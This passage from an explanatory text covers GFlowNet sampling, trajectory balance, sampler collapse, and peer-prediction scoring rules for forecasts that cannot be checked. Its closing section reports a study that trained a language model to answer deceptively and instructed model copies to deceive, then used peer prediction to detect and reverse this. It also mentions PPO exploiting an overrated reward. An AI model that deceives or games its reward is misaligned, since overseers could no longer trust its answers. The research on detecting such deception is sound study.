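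That last kind of selection can give a model wrong probabilities even when its training looks flawless. Suppose mechanics open only machines that sound the alarm in both of two trials, and a developer trains a model on the opened machines, giving it only the first trial as evidence. Fault C accounts for 57% of these machines, so the model learns to report a 0.57 probability of fault C after an alarm. This is perfectly calibrated for the opened machines. But the model also reports 0.57 for machines that sounded the alarm in the first trial and stayed silent in the second. Nobody opens those machines, and 17% of them have fault C.

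## Sampling explanations in proportion to their probability with GFlowNets

A network can report a separate probability for each of three faults, but many explanations consist of parts that combine in too many ways to list. A causal graph, for example, has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, and the arrows never form a loop. There are 29,281 such graphs for five variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. Researchers can often quickly calculate the prior times the likelihood for a single graph. To get its posterior probability, they would have to divide by the sum of these products over all graphs, which takes far too long to compute when there are this many.

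Drawing samples avoids the sum. If a generator produces explanations in proportion to their posterior probability, counting the samples is enough to estimate any probability. For example, if 390 of 1,000 sampled graphs contain a certain arrow, the probability of that arrow is about 0.39. A GFlowNet (generative flow network) is a neural network that learns to generate explanations in these proportions. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 and used it to propose molecules that might bind to a protein.

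### Flows and the trajectory balance loss

*Trajectory balance* (2022) compares a GFlowNet to water running through pipes. A state is a partly or fully built explanation, such as a graph with some of its arrows, and an action adds one part to it. A trajectory is a complete sequence of actions from the empty starting state to a finished explanation x. Each finished explanation has a positive reward R(x), which here equals its prior times its likelihood. The water, or flow, enters at the starting state, divides wherever there is a choice of actions, and runs out at the finished explanations. Training aims to make the flow out at each x equal R(x). The network then chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the flow through the current state.

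Suppose that after an alarm, a network diagnoses the machine in two steps. It first decides whether the fault is A, and if not, it chooses between B and C. The rewards for A, B and C are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.16, the products of prior and likelihood from the running example.

| Action | Flow | Probability of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Start → A | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.41 = 0.244 |
| Start → not A | 0.31 | 0.31 / 0.41 = 0.756 |
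| Not A → B | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.31 = 0.484 |
| Not A → C | 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.31 = 0.516 |

The network produces fault C with probability 0.756 × 0.516 = 0.390, which is the fault's posterior probability. The total flow, usually written Z, is 0.41. This is the marginal likelihood of the alarm, so a trained GFlowNet also estimates the quantity used in Bayesian model comparison.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a network to get the highest reward. Here the network would learn to answer C every time, because C has the largest reward, 0.16. It would be wrong 61% of the time even if the engineer's priors and likelihoods were correct, and the owner couldn't tell from its answers that fault B was almost as probable.

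At first the network doesn't know the flows. It learns them by comparing two calculations of the flow along a trajectory τ that ends at x:

loss(τ) = [ln(Z × P_F(τ)) − ln(R(x) × P_B(τ | x))]²

P_F(τ) is the probability that the network takes all the actions in τ. P_B(τ | x) is the share of x's reward assigned to τ, and these shares sum to 1 over all the trajectories that lead to x. Training adjusts Z and P_F, and sometimes P_B, to minimize the loss.

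In the machine example, P_B is always 1 because only one trajectory leads to each fault. A graph with three arrows, however, can be built in six orders. If every trajectory had a probability proportional to R(x), such a graph would appear six times too often relative to a graph with one arrow. Dividing the reward among the six orders prevents this.

The proof that the loss works is short. If the loss is zero on every trajectory, then

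Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x)

for all of them. Adding up both sides over the trajectories that end at x gives Z × P(x) = R(x), where P(x) is the total probability of producing x. Each explanation therefore appears in proportion to its reward. Since the probabilities sum to 1, Z must equal the sum of all the rewards.

This loss never uses the true explanation. It is closely related to the self-consistency penalty for amortized networks. If a network gave faults A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the lowest average loss over the three faults for any choice of Z would be 0.76, which equals the self-consistency penalty for that report.

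### Markov chains and variational inference

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the traditional way to sample from a posterior, also needs only the prior times the likelihood. It starts from one explanation and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as adding or removing an arrow, which it accepts with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two rewards. In a long enough run, it visits each explanation in proportion to its probability. But if two graphs are equally probable and every graph between them is a thousand times less probable, the chain will accept only about one in a thousand proposed steps from one toward the other. A GFlowNet builds each sample from scratch, so it doesn't have to move from one graph to the other, though it does have to encounter both during training.

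Variational inference trains a generator to approximate the posterior, usually by minimizing the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is an average over the generator's own samples. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) proves that when the generator trains only on its own samples, trajectory balance changes it in the same direction on average. The methods differ when the training samples come from elsewhere, such as a store of earlier samples or a more random version of the generator. Variational inference then has to reweight the samples, which can make training very noisy, but a GFlowNet can use them without reweighting.

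Outside samples matter because a network that trains only on its own samples can miss an explanation almost entirely. Suppose a network produces fault A once in a thousand samples, divides the rest between B and C in the correct ratio, and has learned Z = 0.31 instead of 0.41. Its loss is practically zero whenever it produces B or C. A trajectory that ends at A has a loss of 33, but these trajectories are so rare that the average loss is only 0.03. The network therefore gets little training that would correct the error, even though fault A has a posterior probability of 0.244. Including fault A more often in the training samples would quickly reveal the error.

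Researchers have yet to settle how best to choose these samples. Atanackovic and Bengio were surprised to find, in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (2024), that GFlowNets are sensitive to training on samples from other sources. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows that a common method, taking some actions at random, can keep returning to regions that the network already represents well while the network misrepresents other probable regions.

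Theorists have also asked what a small but nonzero loss guarantees. *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* proves that reducing the trajectory balance loss brings the sampler closer to its target, and that the quantity minimized is an upper bound on the divergence between them. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates errors in the final distribution to several versions of the loss. Such bounds depend on their conditions, and none can hold for every Z when the loss is averaged only over the network's own samples. The network that neglects fault A, for example, has an average loss of 0.03 but a reverse divergence of 0.27 from the posterior.

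### Causal graphs

Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, applied the method to graphs whose arrows describe how variables depend on one another. Reading the arrows as causes requires further assumptions. Their network starts from a graph with no arrows and, at each step, either adds one or stops. A filter blocks any arrow that would close a loop. The reward is the graph's prior probability times the marginal likelihood of the data, which averages over the strengths of the dependencies. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) extends the approach to sample these strengths along with the graph.

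With five variables, the researchers could calculate the exact posterior by going through all 29,281 graphs. They did this for 20 randomly generated graphs, with 100 data points each. The network's estimates of the probabilities of features such as individual arrows correlated strongly with the exact values.

This check isn't possible for larger problems. For one test, the researchers used measurements of 11 proteins in 853 human immune cells and compared the sampled arrows with a graph biologists proposed. The GFlowNet had an AUROC of 0.541, and six other methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548, so none ranked the arrows much better than guessing. These scores are weak evidence about the sampling, because the proposed graph may be wrong or incomplete.

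A second test used 5,400 measurements, some from cells in which biologists had disturbed particular proteins. For these data, earlier researchers had calculated the exact probability of each arrow, which gave an AUROC of 0.816. The GFlowNet scored 0.700 and an MCMC method 0.665. The gap between 0.700 and 0.816 suggests that the GFlowNet did not closely match the exact posterior.

The experiments also tested whether the methods preserve uncertainty that the data cannot resolve. Some groups of graphs fit passive observations equally well, for example when the graphs differ only in the direction of an arrow. The exact posterior in this setup gives the graphs in such a group equal probability. On the protein data, the GFlowNet produced several graphs from such groups, while a variational method called BCD Nets returned only two distinct graphs in 1,000 samples.

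Deleu and colleagues found that training became harder with more data. The posterior then concentrates on a few graphs, so adding a single arrow can multiply or divide the reward by an enormous factor, and the network has to reproduce these jumps. Scaling down the log-rewards would make training easier, but the network would learn a flatter distribution than the posterior.

### Chains of reasoning as latent variables

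A language model picks each word based on the words before it, so it can't directly produce a passage that has to lead to a given ending. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, give the example of a story about a hungry cat that is later sleepy and no longer hungry. A good middle sentence would explain the ending by saying that the cat ate a mouse. Bayes' rule gives the probability of this explanation.

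The same formula applies to the chain of reasoning between a question and its answer:

P(chain | question, answer) = P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain) / P(answer | question)

The chain is a latent variable, with the first factor as its prior and the second as its likelihood. The language model can calculate both for any given chain. The denominator sums over every possible chain, and there are too many to add up, so Hu and colleagues trained a copy of the model as a GFlowNet with the numerator as its reward.

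The researchers first tested the method on a task with a known target distribution. They prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. The original model produced some numbers far more often than others. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution was 3.37, about what one would get by spreading all the probability evenly over three or four numbers. Training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, made the model produce valid numbers but left the skew in place, because all valid numbers earned the same reward. After GFlowNet training, the divergence was 0.0000975. Chance alone would give a perfect generator about the same divergence in a sample of 512,000 numbers, the size the researchers plotted.

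The second task was to decide whether a sentence from a movie review states facts or expresses an opinion. The researchers used a few labeled sentences to train the model to write a reason before answering. For each new sentence, the model wrote ten reasons, answered once after each, and took the majority answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | 10 labeled reviews | 20 | 50 |
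|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Supervised training on the answers | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet training | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet, then supervised training | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |

Sampling reasons helped when labels were scarce, but with 50 labeled reviews it made almost no difference.

In the third task, the model solved sums and differences with a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time, so it had to plan the steps. The training data contained 1,000 problems with answers and 50 more with worked solutions. Every problem had three or four numbers.

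| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (none in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet training | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO found chains that the original model rewarded highly but that didn't use the calculator correctly. The GFlowNet spread its samples over many chains, so it depended less on the few that the reward overrated. The accuracy gains are large, but they don't show that the sampled chains followed the posterior. Only the random-number test measured the whole distribution, and its target was much simpler.

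### Collapse in larger language models

Later researchers have used GFlowNets to train language models for mathematical reasoning, prompt writing and red-teaming (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave), according to a short survey in *GFlowPO* (2026). In practice, the samplers often cover only a small part of the distribution they should represent. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (Wang, Lu and Wang, 2026) identifies two forms of this failure: prefix collapse, in which nearly all the samples begin the same way, and length bias, in which they are systematically too short or too long.

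They attribute both to the training method. The reward arrives only when the text is complete, so the network gets little information about which opening words were good. A few successful texts then dominate the updates, and their opening words become more probable. Many researchers also store successful samples and train on them again, which strengthens the same openings.

Wang and colleagues tested this on writing arithmetic expressions that equal 24, a task whose solutions they could list completely. Their figures imply about 6,400 solutions, all with the same task reward. They tried several ways of selecting the stored samples and several losses. One loss, subtrajectory balance, compares flows along parts of a trajectory as well as the whole. Their own loss, RapTB, adds a term to trajectory balance that gives the opening of a text partial credit for later rewards. The divergence in the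 last column rises when the sampler neglects solutions.

| Stored samples | Loss | Distinct solutions | Correct outputs | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rewards | Trajectory balance | 5 | 100% | 11.40 |
| Highest rewards | Subtrajectory balance | 325 | 23% | 0.87 |
| Highest rewards | RapTB | 247 | 99% | 4.48 |
| High rewards, varied content and length | Trajectory balance | 642 | 100% | 0.44 |
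| High rewards, varied content and length | Subtrajectory balance | 331 | 6% | 0.29 |
| High rewards, varied content and length | RapTB | 1,337 | 99% | 0.62 |
| Drawn from the full list of solutions | Trajectory balance | 5,198 | 92% | 0.07 |
| Drawn from the full list of solutions | RapTB | 5,221 | 95% | 0.06 |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who wants probabilities, because every output was correct but the sampler had practically reduced 6,400 equally good answers to five. The choice of stored samples mattered more than the loss. The samplers covered most of the solutions only when the researchers supplied those solutions, which nobody can do when there are too many explanations to list.

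Readers also need the other columns to interpret the divergence. Subtrajectory balance has the lowest divergence in the middle group although 94% of its expressions were wrong, so this measure evidently doesn't penalize wrong outputs. Wang and colleagues found that the subtrajectory balance loss can fall when the network changes only how readily it stops writing. The problem persisted in molecule generation, where only 31% of outputs were valid with a 3-billion-parameter model and 80% with a 32-billion-parameter model.

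The partial credit in RapTB generally pulls the network slightly away from sampling in exact proportion to the reward. The paper proves an upper bound on the resulting trajectory balance loss, and that bound shrinks to zero as the weight of the extra term does.

Length causes a related problem in *PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models without using any correct answers. The target is the model's own distribution over responses, with each probability raised to a power α and the results rescaled to sum to 1. A power above 1 makes probable responses more probable, and a power below 1 makes the probabilities more even.

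A response's probability is the product of its word probabilities, so each long response is very improbable. If each word has a probability of one half, a response of 10 words is about a thousand times more probable than one of 20 words, and with α = 4 about a trillion times more probable. When Chen and colleagues trained on this target with ordinary trajectory balance, the responses quickly became extremely short. They therefore divided the mismatch by the length of the response and let the normalizing constant depend on length. This changes the target but preserves the order of any two responses of equal length, and in a test on one trained model about 91% of all pairs kept their order.

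They trained on 18,000 mathematics questions and measured average accuracy over six benchmarks. For the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were as follows.

| Method | Correct answers used in training? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 25.0% |
| Less random choice of each word | No | 35.9% |
| MCMC sampling from the powered distribution | No | 39.8% |
| PowerFlow | No | 42.2% |
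| GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | Yes | 42.4% |

PowerFlow nearly matched training with correct answers because the original model already gave good reasoning a fairly high probability. When the model favors a wrong answer, the same procedure would make that answer more frequent.

A sampler of this kind is useful for finding answers, but it no longer returns them in proportion to the model's posterior probabilities. Raising the posteriors of the three faults to the fourth power and renormalizing changes them from 0.244, 0.366 and 0.390 to 0.079, 0.401 and 0.519. The odds of fault C against fault A rise from 1.6 to 6.6 without any new evidence.

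### A sampler is only as good as its reward

The trajectory balance proof holds for any positive reward, even an inaccurate one. If the engineer's likelihoods are wrong, a perfect GFlowNet will sample from the wrong posterior with zero loss. When a language model supplies the reward, the GFlowNet learns to sample from the posterior implied by that model's probabilities. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, so it doesn't correct false beliefs or poor calibration.

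In the random-number test, the researchers knew that the target was uniform and could write the correct reward themselves. For a question such as why a government fell, the prior and the likelihood would both come from the language model. If its training text repeated a popular but mistaken account, chains that follow this account would earn high rewards, and the sampler would produce them often. Drawing more samples would estimate the model's probabilities more precisely without correcting the mistake.

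Text explanations add a further complication, because a language model splits an explanation's probability among its possible wordings. Suppose a model gives "the bearing is worn" a reward of 0.020, and gives "the impeller is cracked" and "there is a crack in the impeller" 0.015 each. The bearing sentence will appear most often among the samples, but a cracked impeller is the more probable explanation, because its two wordings total 0.030. To estimate an explanation's probability, one has to group the samples by meaning before counting them.

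### Testing whether the sampler learned its target

A GFlowNet can sample incorrectly even when its reward is correct, and for large problems nobody can compare its distribution with the full target. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) studies how these errors arise and how to detect them.

They show that the effect of an error depends on how much flow passes through the place where it occurs. Suppose a network makes ten yes-or-no choices to reach one of 1,024 equally probable explanations. If it doubles the flow into one branch at the first choice, it takes that branch two thirds of the time instead of half, which misplaces a sixth of the total probability. If it doubles the flow into a single finished explanation instead, it misplaces only about a thousandth. The researchers also changed a loss that checks one action at a time, weighting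 each action in inverse proportion to the number of finished explanations still reachable after it, so that early choices counted for less and no single term dominated the loss. This sped up training on the two of four test problems where early choices had dominated the loss, and made little difference on the others.

Some errors come from the network's design, and more training cannot remove them. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use a graph neural network, which describes each point by repeatedly combining information from its neighbors. Such a network can compute the same description for two possible additions that lead to different graphs, and it must then give them equal probability. In one of the paper's examples, the two resulting graphs have rewards of 4 and 8, so the correct probabilities are one third and two thirds, but the network can only give each a half. Giving the network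 the graph that each addition would produce as input solves this problem.

Researchers commonly judge GFlowNets by how many high-reward objects they find, or by the average reward of their samples. One popular measure, called accuracy, divides the samples' average reward by the average reward under the target distribution and caps the result at 1. In the machine example, correct sampling gives an average reward of 0.142. A sampler that always answers C averages 0.16, so its accuracy is 1, the maximum.

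The same thing happened in the experiments. Da Silva and colleagues trained two types of GFlowNet without requiring the final flows to equal the rewards, an omission they prove can lead to the wrong distribution. Both types scored 100% on this accuracy measure on every task where they were tested. Ordinary trajectory balance scored between 81% and 97%, even though it had learned the target much better. The researchers have reason to believe that some published comparisons used the faulty versions.

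They propose a different test, called flow consistency in subgraphs. It picks a small set of explanations, rescales the sampler's probabilities and the rewards so that each sum to 1 within the set, and measures the difference between the two, averaged over many sets. The sum over all explanations cancels out, so the test doesn't need it. In two tasks small enough to calculate the true error, the test's rank correlation with that error was 0.99 and 0.90, and the test was up to a thousand times faster.

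Applied to a sampler that never produces fault A but divides its answers correctly between B and C, the test gives these results:

| Set | Correct probabilities | Sampler's probabilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.400, 0.600 | 0, 1 | 0.400 |
| A and C | 0.385, 0.615 | 0, 1 | 0.385 |
| B and C | 0.484, 0.516 | 0.484, 0.516 | 0 |

The average difference is 0.26, close to the true error of 0.24, but only because someone included fault A in the sets. In practice, da Silva and colleagues form the sets from explanations produced by a sampling procedure. If those explanations came only from this sampler, every set would contain only B and C, and the measured error would be zero.

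## Scoring reports against other reports

When nobody opens the machine, the owner can still ask several engineers about it and compare their reports. Teachers face the same problem when students grade one another's work, as do companies that ask people whether a post is misinformation. People scored against someone else's answer will ordinarily predict that answer, like the technician who wrote down "C" after every alarm. Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules that avoid this by accounting for how the reports relate to one another or to the truth.

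### From paying for agreement to peer prediction

Suppose most of the owner's machines have fault A, so everyone starts with priors of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Two engineers each run one trial of the same machine in private and report whether the alarm sounded. An engineer who hears the alarm gives a probability of 0.417 that her colleague heard it too. If the owner pays them for matching reports, she can expect to earn more by reporting silence, because an honest colleague will report silence 58% of the time. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) points out that paying for agreement elicits only common knowledge, which here is that alarms are rare.

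Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a solution in 2005 and called it peer prediction. The owner turns each report into a forecast of the colleague's report and applies a strictly proper score S to that forecast:

payment = S(P(colleague's signal | reported signal), colleague's report)

If she reports an alarm, the owner enters a forecast of 0.417 on her behalf. If she reports silence, he enters 0.238, which is the chance that her colleague heard an alarm when she did not.

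| She heard | She reports | Forecast entered for her | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 0.417 | 0.243 |
| Alarm | Silence | 0.238 | 0.275 |
| Silence | Silence | 0.238 | 0.181 |
| Silence | Alarm | 0.417 | 0.213 |

She now does best by reporting honestly, because the owner then enters the belief she really holds. But the owner must know how the two signals are related, and her colleague must be honest too. Honest reporting is therefore only an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating alone.

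Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If both engineers always say "silence", each gets a penalty of 0.057, lower than the 0.199 that honest engineers average. Neither gains by deviating, and the owner learns nothing. According to *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), participants in experiments reached untruthful equilibria more often than the truthful one.

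### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) works even if the owner doesn't know how the signals are related. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Someone who answers k and predicts the shares yⱼ receives

score = ln(xₖ / gₖ) + Σ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the actual share of respondents who answered j and gₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The second term rewards accurate predictions. The first rewards answers that are more common than people collectively predicted.

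This favors honesty because people with a shared prior treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose many engineers each run a trial of the machine. Those who hear the alarm expect 41.7% of the others to have heard it, while those who hear silence expect 23.8%. An engineer who heard the alarm expects "alarm" to be a minority answer, but still more common than the average prediction. If the others are honest, the first term gives her an expected score of 0.13 for reporting the alarm and −0.30 for reporting silence.

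The respondents still need a common prior, and there must be many of them. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2023) add that the second question is extra work for respondents, although the answers to it can also help identify which answer is correct.

### Scoring a probability against a proxy

Peer prediction elicits a signal such as "alarm". To elicit the probability that a claim such as "this machine has fault C" is true, we can replace the missing truth value with an estimate. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) applies a proper score to this estimate, called a proxy, which can be any number between 0 and 1. With the Brier score, the penalty for a report r against a proxy y′ is (r − y′)². The forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the expected value of y′, as she would with a real outcome. She will therefore report her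 own probability if she expects the proxy to equal it on average.

In practice the proxy usually comes from the other forecasts. Liu and colleagues describe a version that moves the average forecast m away from one half by replacing it with m² / (m² + (1 − m)²), so an average of 0.6 becomes 0.69. A forecaster who believes 0.8 but knows that the others will average 0.6 does best to report 0.69. Using data from a large geopolitical tournament, Witkowski and colleagues found that proxy scores were competitive with ordinary proper scores when there were few questions. The outcomes of those questions could be observed later, so the result doesn't show how good the proxy would be for a hidden cause.

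### Correcting for a reference that is sometimes wrong

Surrogate scoring keeps a biased reference and corrects the score for the bias. Suppose a reference answer is "false" for 20% of true claims and "true" for 10% of false ones. If the owner scored reports against it with the uncorrected Brier score, an engineer who thinks a claim is true with probability 0.8 would get her best expected score by reporting 0.66, her probability that the reference answer is "true".

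Let e₁ be the error rate on true claims (0.2) and e₀ the error rate on false ones (0.1). The corrected loss for a report r is

reference "true": [(1 − e₀) × loss(r, true) − e₁ × loss(r, false)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

reference "false": [(1 − e₁) × loss(r, false) − e₀ × loss(r, true)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

For a report of 0.8, the ordinary Brier loss is 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. The corrected losses are therefore (0.9 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.64) / 0.7 = −0.131 and (0.8 × 0.64 − 0.1 × 0.04) / 0.7 = 0.726.

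| | Reference "true" | Reference "false" | Average corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected loss for a report of 0.8 | −0.131 | 0.726 | |
| Frequency if the claim is true | 80% | 20% | 0.04 |
| Frequency if the claim is false | 10% | 90% | 0.64 |

In each case the average equals the loss computed from the real answer, so an honest report has the lowest expected loss. The correction fails only if e₀ + e₁ = 1, because the reference is then "true" equally often for true and false claims, which violates the identifiability condition.

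The same method works for three faults. Suppose the reference names the right fault half the time and each wrong fault a quarter of the time. The corrected loss is then three times the loss for the fault it names, minus the losses for the other two. For the original posteriors of 0.244, 0.366 and 0.390, the corrected loss is 1.394 if the reference names A, 0.419 if it names B and 0.224 if it names C. If the fault is C, the corrected loss averages 0.565, which is the usual Brier loss.

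A single score can be unreliable even when the average is correct. With error rates of 40% in both directions, the corrected losses for a report of 0.8 would be −1.16 and 1.84. They would still average 0.04 on true claims, but the owner would need about twelve times as many claims to measure a forecaster's average loss with the same precision.

### Estimating the error rates without the truth

The owner can draw the reference from the other reports. Liu and colleagues pick another forecaster at random and draw "true" with the probability that this person reported. They then estimate the error rates from how often such references agree. Suppose 60% of the claims are true and the error rates are again 0.2 and 0.1. With p for the share of true claims, the owner can observe three frequencies:

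| Frequency | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One reference reads "true" | p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀ | 0.520 |
| Two references both read "true" | p(1 − e₁)² + (1 − p)e₀² | 0.388 |
| Three references all read "true" | p(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p)e₀³ | 0.308 |

The squares and cubes appear because the references are independent once we know whether the claim is true. The three equations in three unknowns have two solutions. In the other solution, only 40% of the claims are true, and the references read "true" for 10% of true claims and 80% of false ones. This is the same ambiguity as exchanging the names of two faults. To choose between the solutions, the owner needs to know whether more or less than half of the claims are true.

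The method requires at least three forecasters per claim and many claims across which each forecaster's reliability and reporting strategy stay the same. Under these conditions, with enough claims and forecasters, honesty is the best such strategy whatever the others do, as long as the others' reports carry some information. This is a stronger guarantee than peer prediction or the truth serum offers. The method also removes the reward for blanket answers. If everyone always answers "true", all three frequencies equal 1, the estimated error rates are 0 and 1, and the owner pays nothing.

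A question such as the origin of Covid-19 doesn't come with hundreds of similar ones. An analyst could pool it with other disputed outbreaks, but would have to assume that experts are equally reliable on all of them.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a method for a single question. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a fixed probability. If a forecaster changes the probability from q₀ to q and the final forecast is f, she receives

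payment = f × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

An engineer who raises the probability of fault C from 0.2 to 0.39 earns 0.29 if the market ends at 0.6 and loses 0.18 if it ends at 0.1. The final forecast stands in for the truth because the final forecaster has seen the most information. If everyone is honest, the engineer expects the final forecast to equal her own probability on average.

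But she might mislead later forecasters and profit from their mistake. If the evidence is independent, a false report multiplies their odds by a constant factor. Doubling the odds moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.67, but it moves 0.99 only to 0.995, so false reports matter little once later forecasters have enough evidence. The last few forecasters' reports could still influence the outcome, so those forecasters get a flat fee. If nobody changes the forecast, the market pays zero, because ln 1 = 0.

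The proof assumes rational, risk-neutral forecasters with a common prior and signals that are independent given the truth. It also requires a large enough pool of informed people. That requirement is hard to meet for historical explanations, where all the surviving evidence together may leave the probability near one half.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of these methods, regards the design as sequential peer prediction rather than a true market, since all trades go through a market maker. It is more skeptical of ordinary markets that pay according to their own final price, which it compares to a bubble with no fundamental value. The organizers of one market on whether scientific findings would replicate settled it at the final prices because the replications took too long. The forecasts were right 75% of the time, but the traders had expected to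 be paid according to the replication results, so their accuracy isn't evidence that a self-settling market works.

### Tests on human forecasters

Liu and colleagues applied surrogate scoring to 14 existing datasets whose answers they knew but withheld from the method. Seven came from geopolitical forecasting competitions and seven from MIT studies with questions about state capitals, art prices and trivia. On nine of the datasets, forecasters' surrogate and real scores had a correlation above 0.8 under all three scoring rules tested. The surrogate scores underestimated the real losses by about 20%. Shared errors could cause this kind of underestimate, because they make forecasters agree with the reference too often.

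The forecasters were not paid according to these scores, so the tests show how well the scores measure accuracy, but not whether they make people honest.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used five peer-based scores to select the best forecasters in a similar collection of 14 datasets. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top 10% of forecasters or the top ten, whichever was more. Their Brier scale runs from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.5.

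| Dataset | Majority correct | Average of everyone | Average of those with the best surrogate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical forecasts, second set | 92% | 0.174 | 0.079 |
| MIT study 1c | 74% | 0.347 | 0.114 |
| MIT study 2 | 61% | 0.480 | 0.474 |
| MIT study 4a | 62% | 0.473 | 0.522 |
| MIT study 1a | 58% | 0.452 | 0.359 |
| Mean of all 14 | | 0.290 | 0.225 |

Selection usually helped, even in study 1a, where the majority was right only slightly more often than not. But in study 4a, the groups selected using each of the five scores did worse than both the full crowd and a constant answer of 0.5. A statistical model that inferred the answers directly from the pattern of forecasts was even less reliable, scoring a perfect 0 in study 1c but 0.841 in study 2.

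Without known answers, an owner couldn't tell which of these situations applied. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposed surrogate scores for forecasts about whether scientific claims would replicate. It cautions that without ground truth, nobody can be sure the method has found the best experts.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Two or more models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, calculates how probable one model's answer (the target) is with and without seeing another's (the source). The source then receives

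score = ln P(target | source) − ln P(target)

added up over all targets and experts. In their example, the question asks when a rule of legal evidence doesn't apply, and one model gives an absurd answer about mind readers. Seeing that answer lowers the log-probability of another model's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so it costs the absurd answer 16.4 points.

If all the models share a prior and the expert reports its probabilities honestly, the source's expected score is the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Altering an answer can't increase its mutual information with another answer, so no other equilibrium has a higher expected score than honesty. But a reversible code leaves mutual information unchanged, so if every model swapped "true" and "false" and the expert's predictions accounted for the swap, they would all score the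 same as honest models. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the result for models with different priors, if there are many participants and experts from the same population.

In the training experiment, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to give deceptive answers. They then tried to reverse this by training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low scores. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The original model was right 50.8% of the time.

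| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after peer-prediction training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

This worked better than training on grades from a judge model with 7 billion parameters. But the answers came from four copies of Llama, only one of which had instructions to deceive, so most answers were honest.

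In further tests, the researchers gave copies of the same model honest or deceptive instructions and checked whether they could tell the copies apart by their scores. The participants had 2 to 27 billion parameters and the experts 135 million to 7 billion. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the experts. It generally worked better with weaker experts. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms its predictions more and loses more points.

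The trend was uneven. With Qwen2.5-7B as the participant, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, 77% at 1.5 billion, 44% at 3 billion and 74% at 7 billion. The largest participant, with 405 billion parameters, was tested only on answer quality, where larger models tended to score higher.

Detecting instructed deception is also easier than detecting mistakes. The correlation between a peer-prediction score and whether the answer was correct was 0.19 with the 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. These correlations are low partly because correctness is a yes-or-no variable. When the researchers compared average scores with average accuracy across topics, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge and 0.02 in the humanities,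 which are closer than mathematics to questions such as why a government fell.

### Agreeing on something other than the truth

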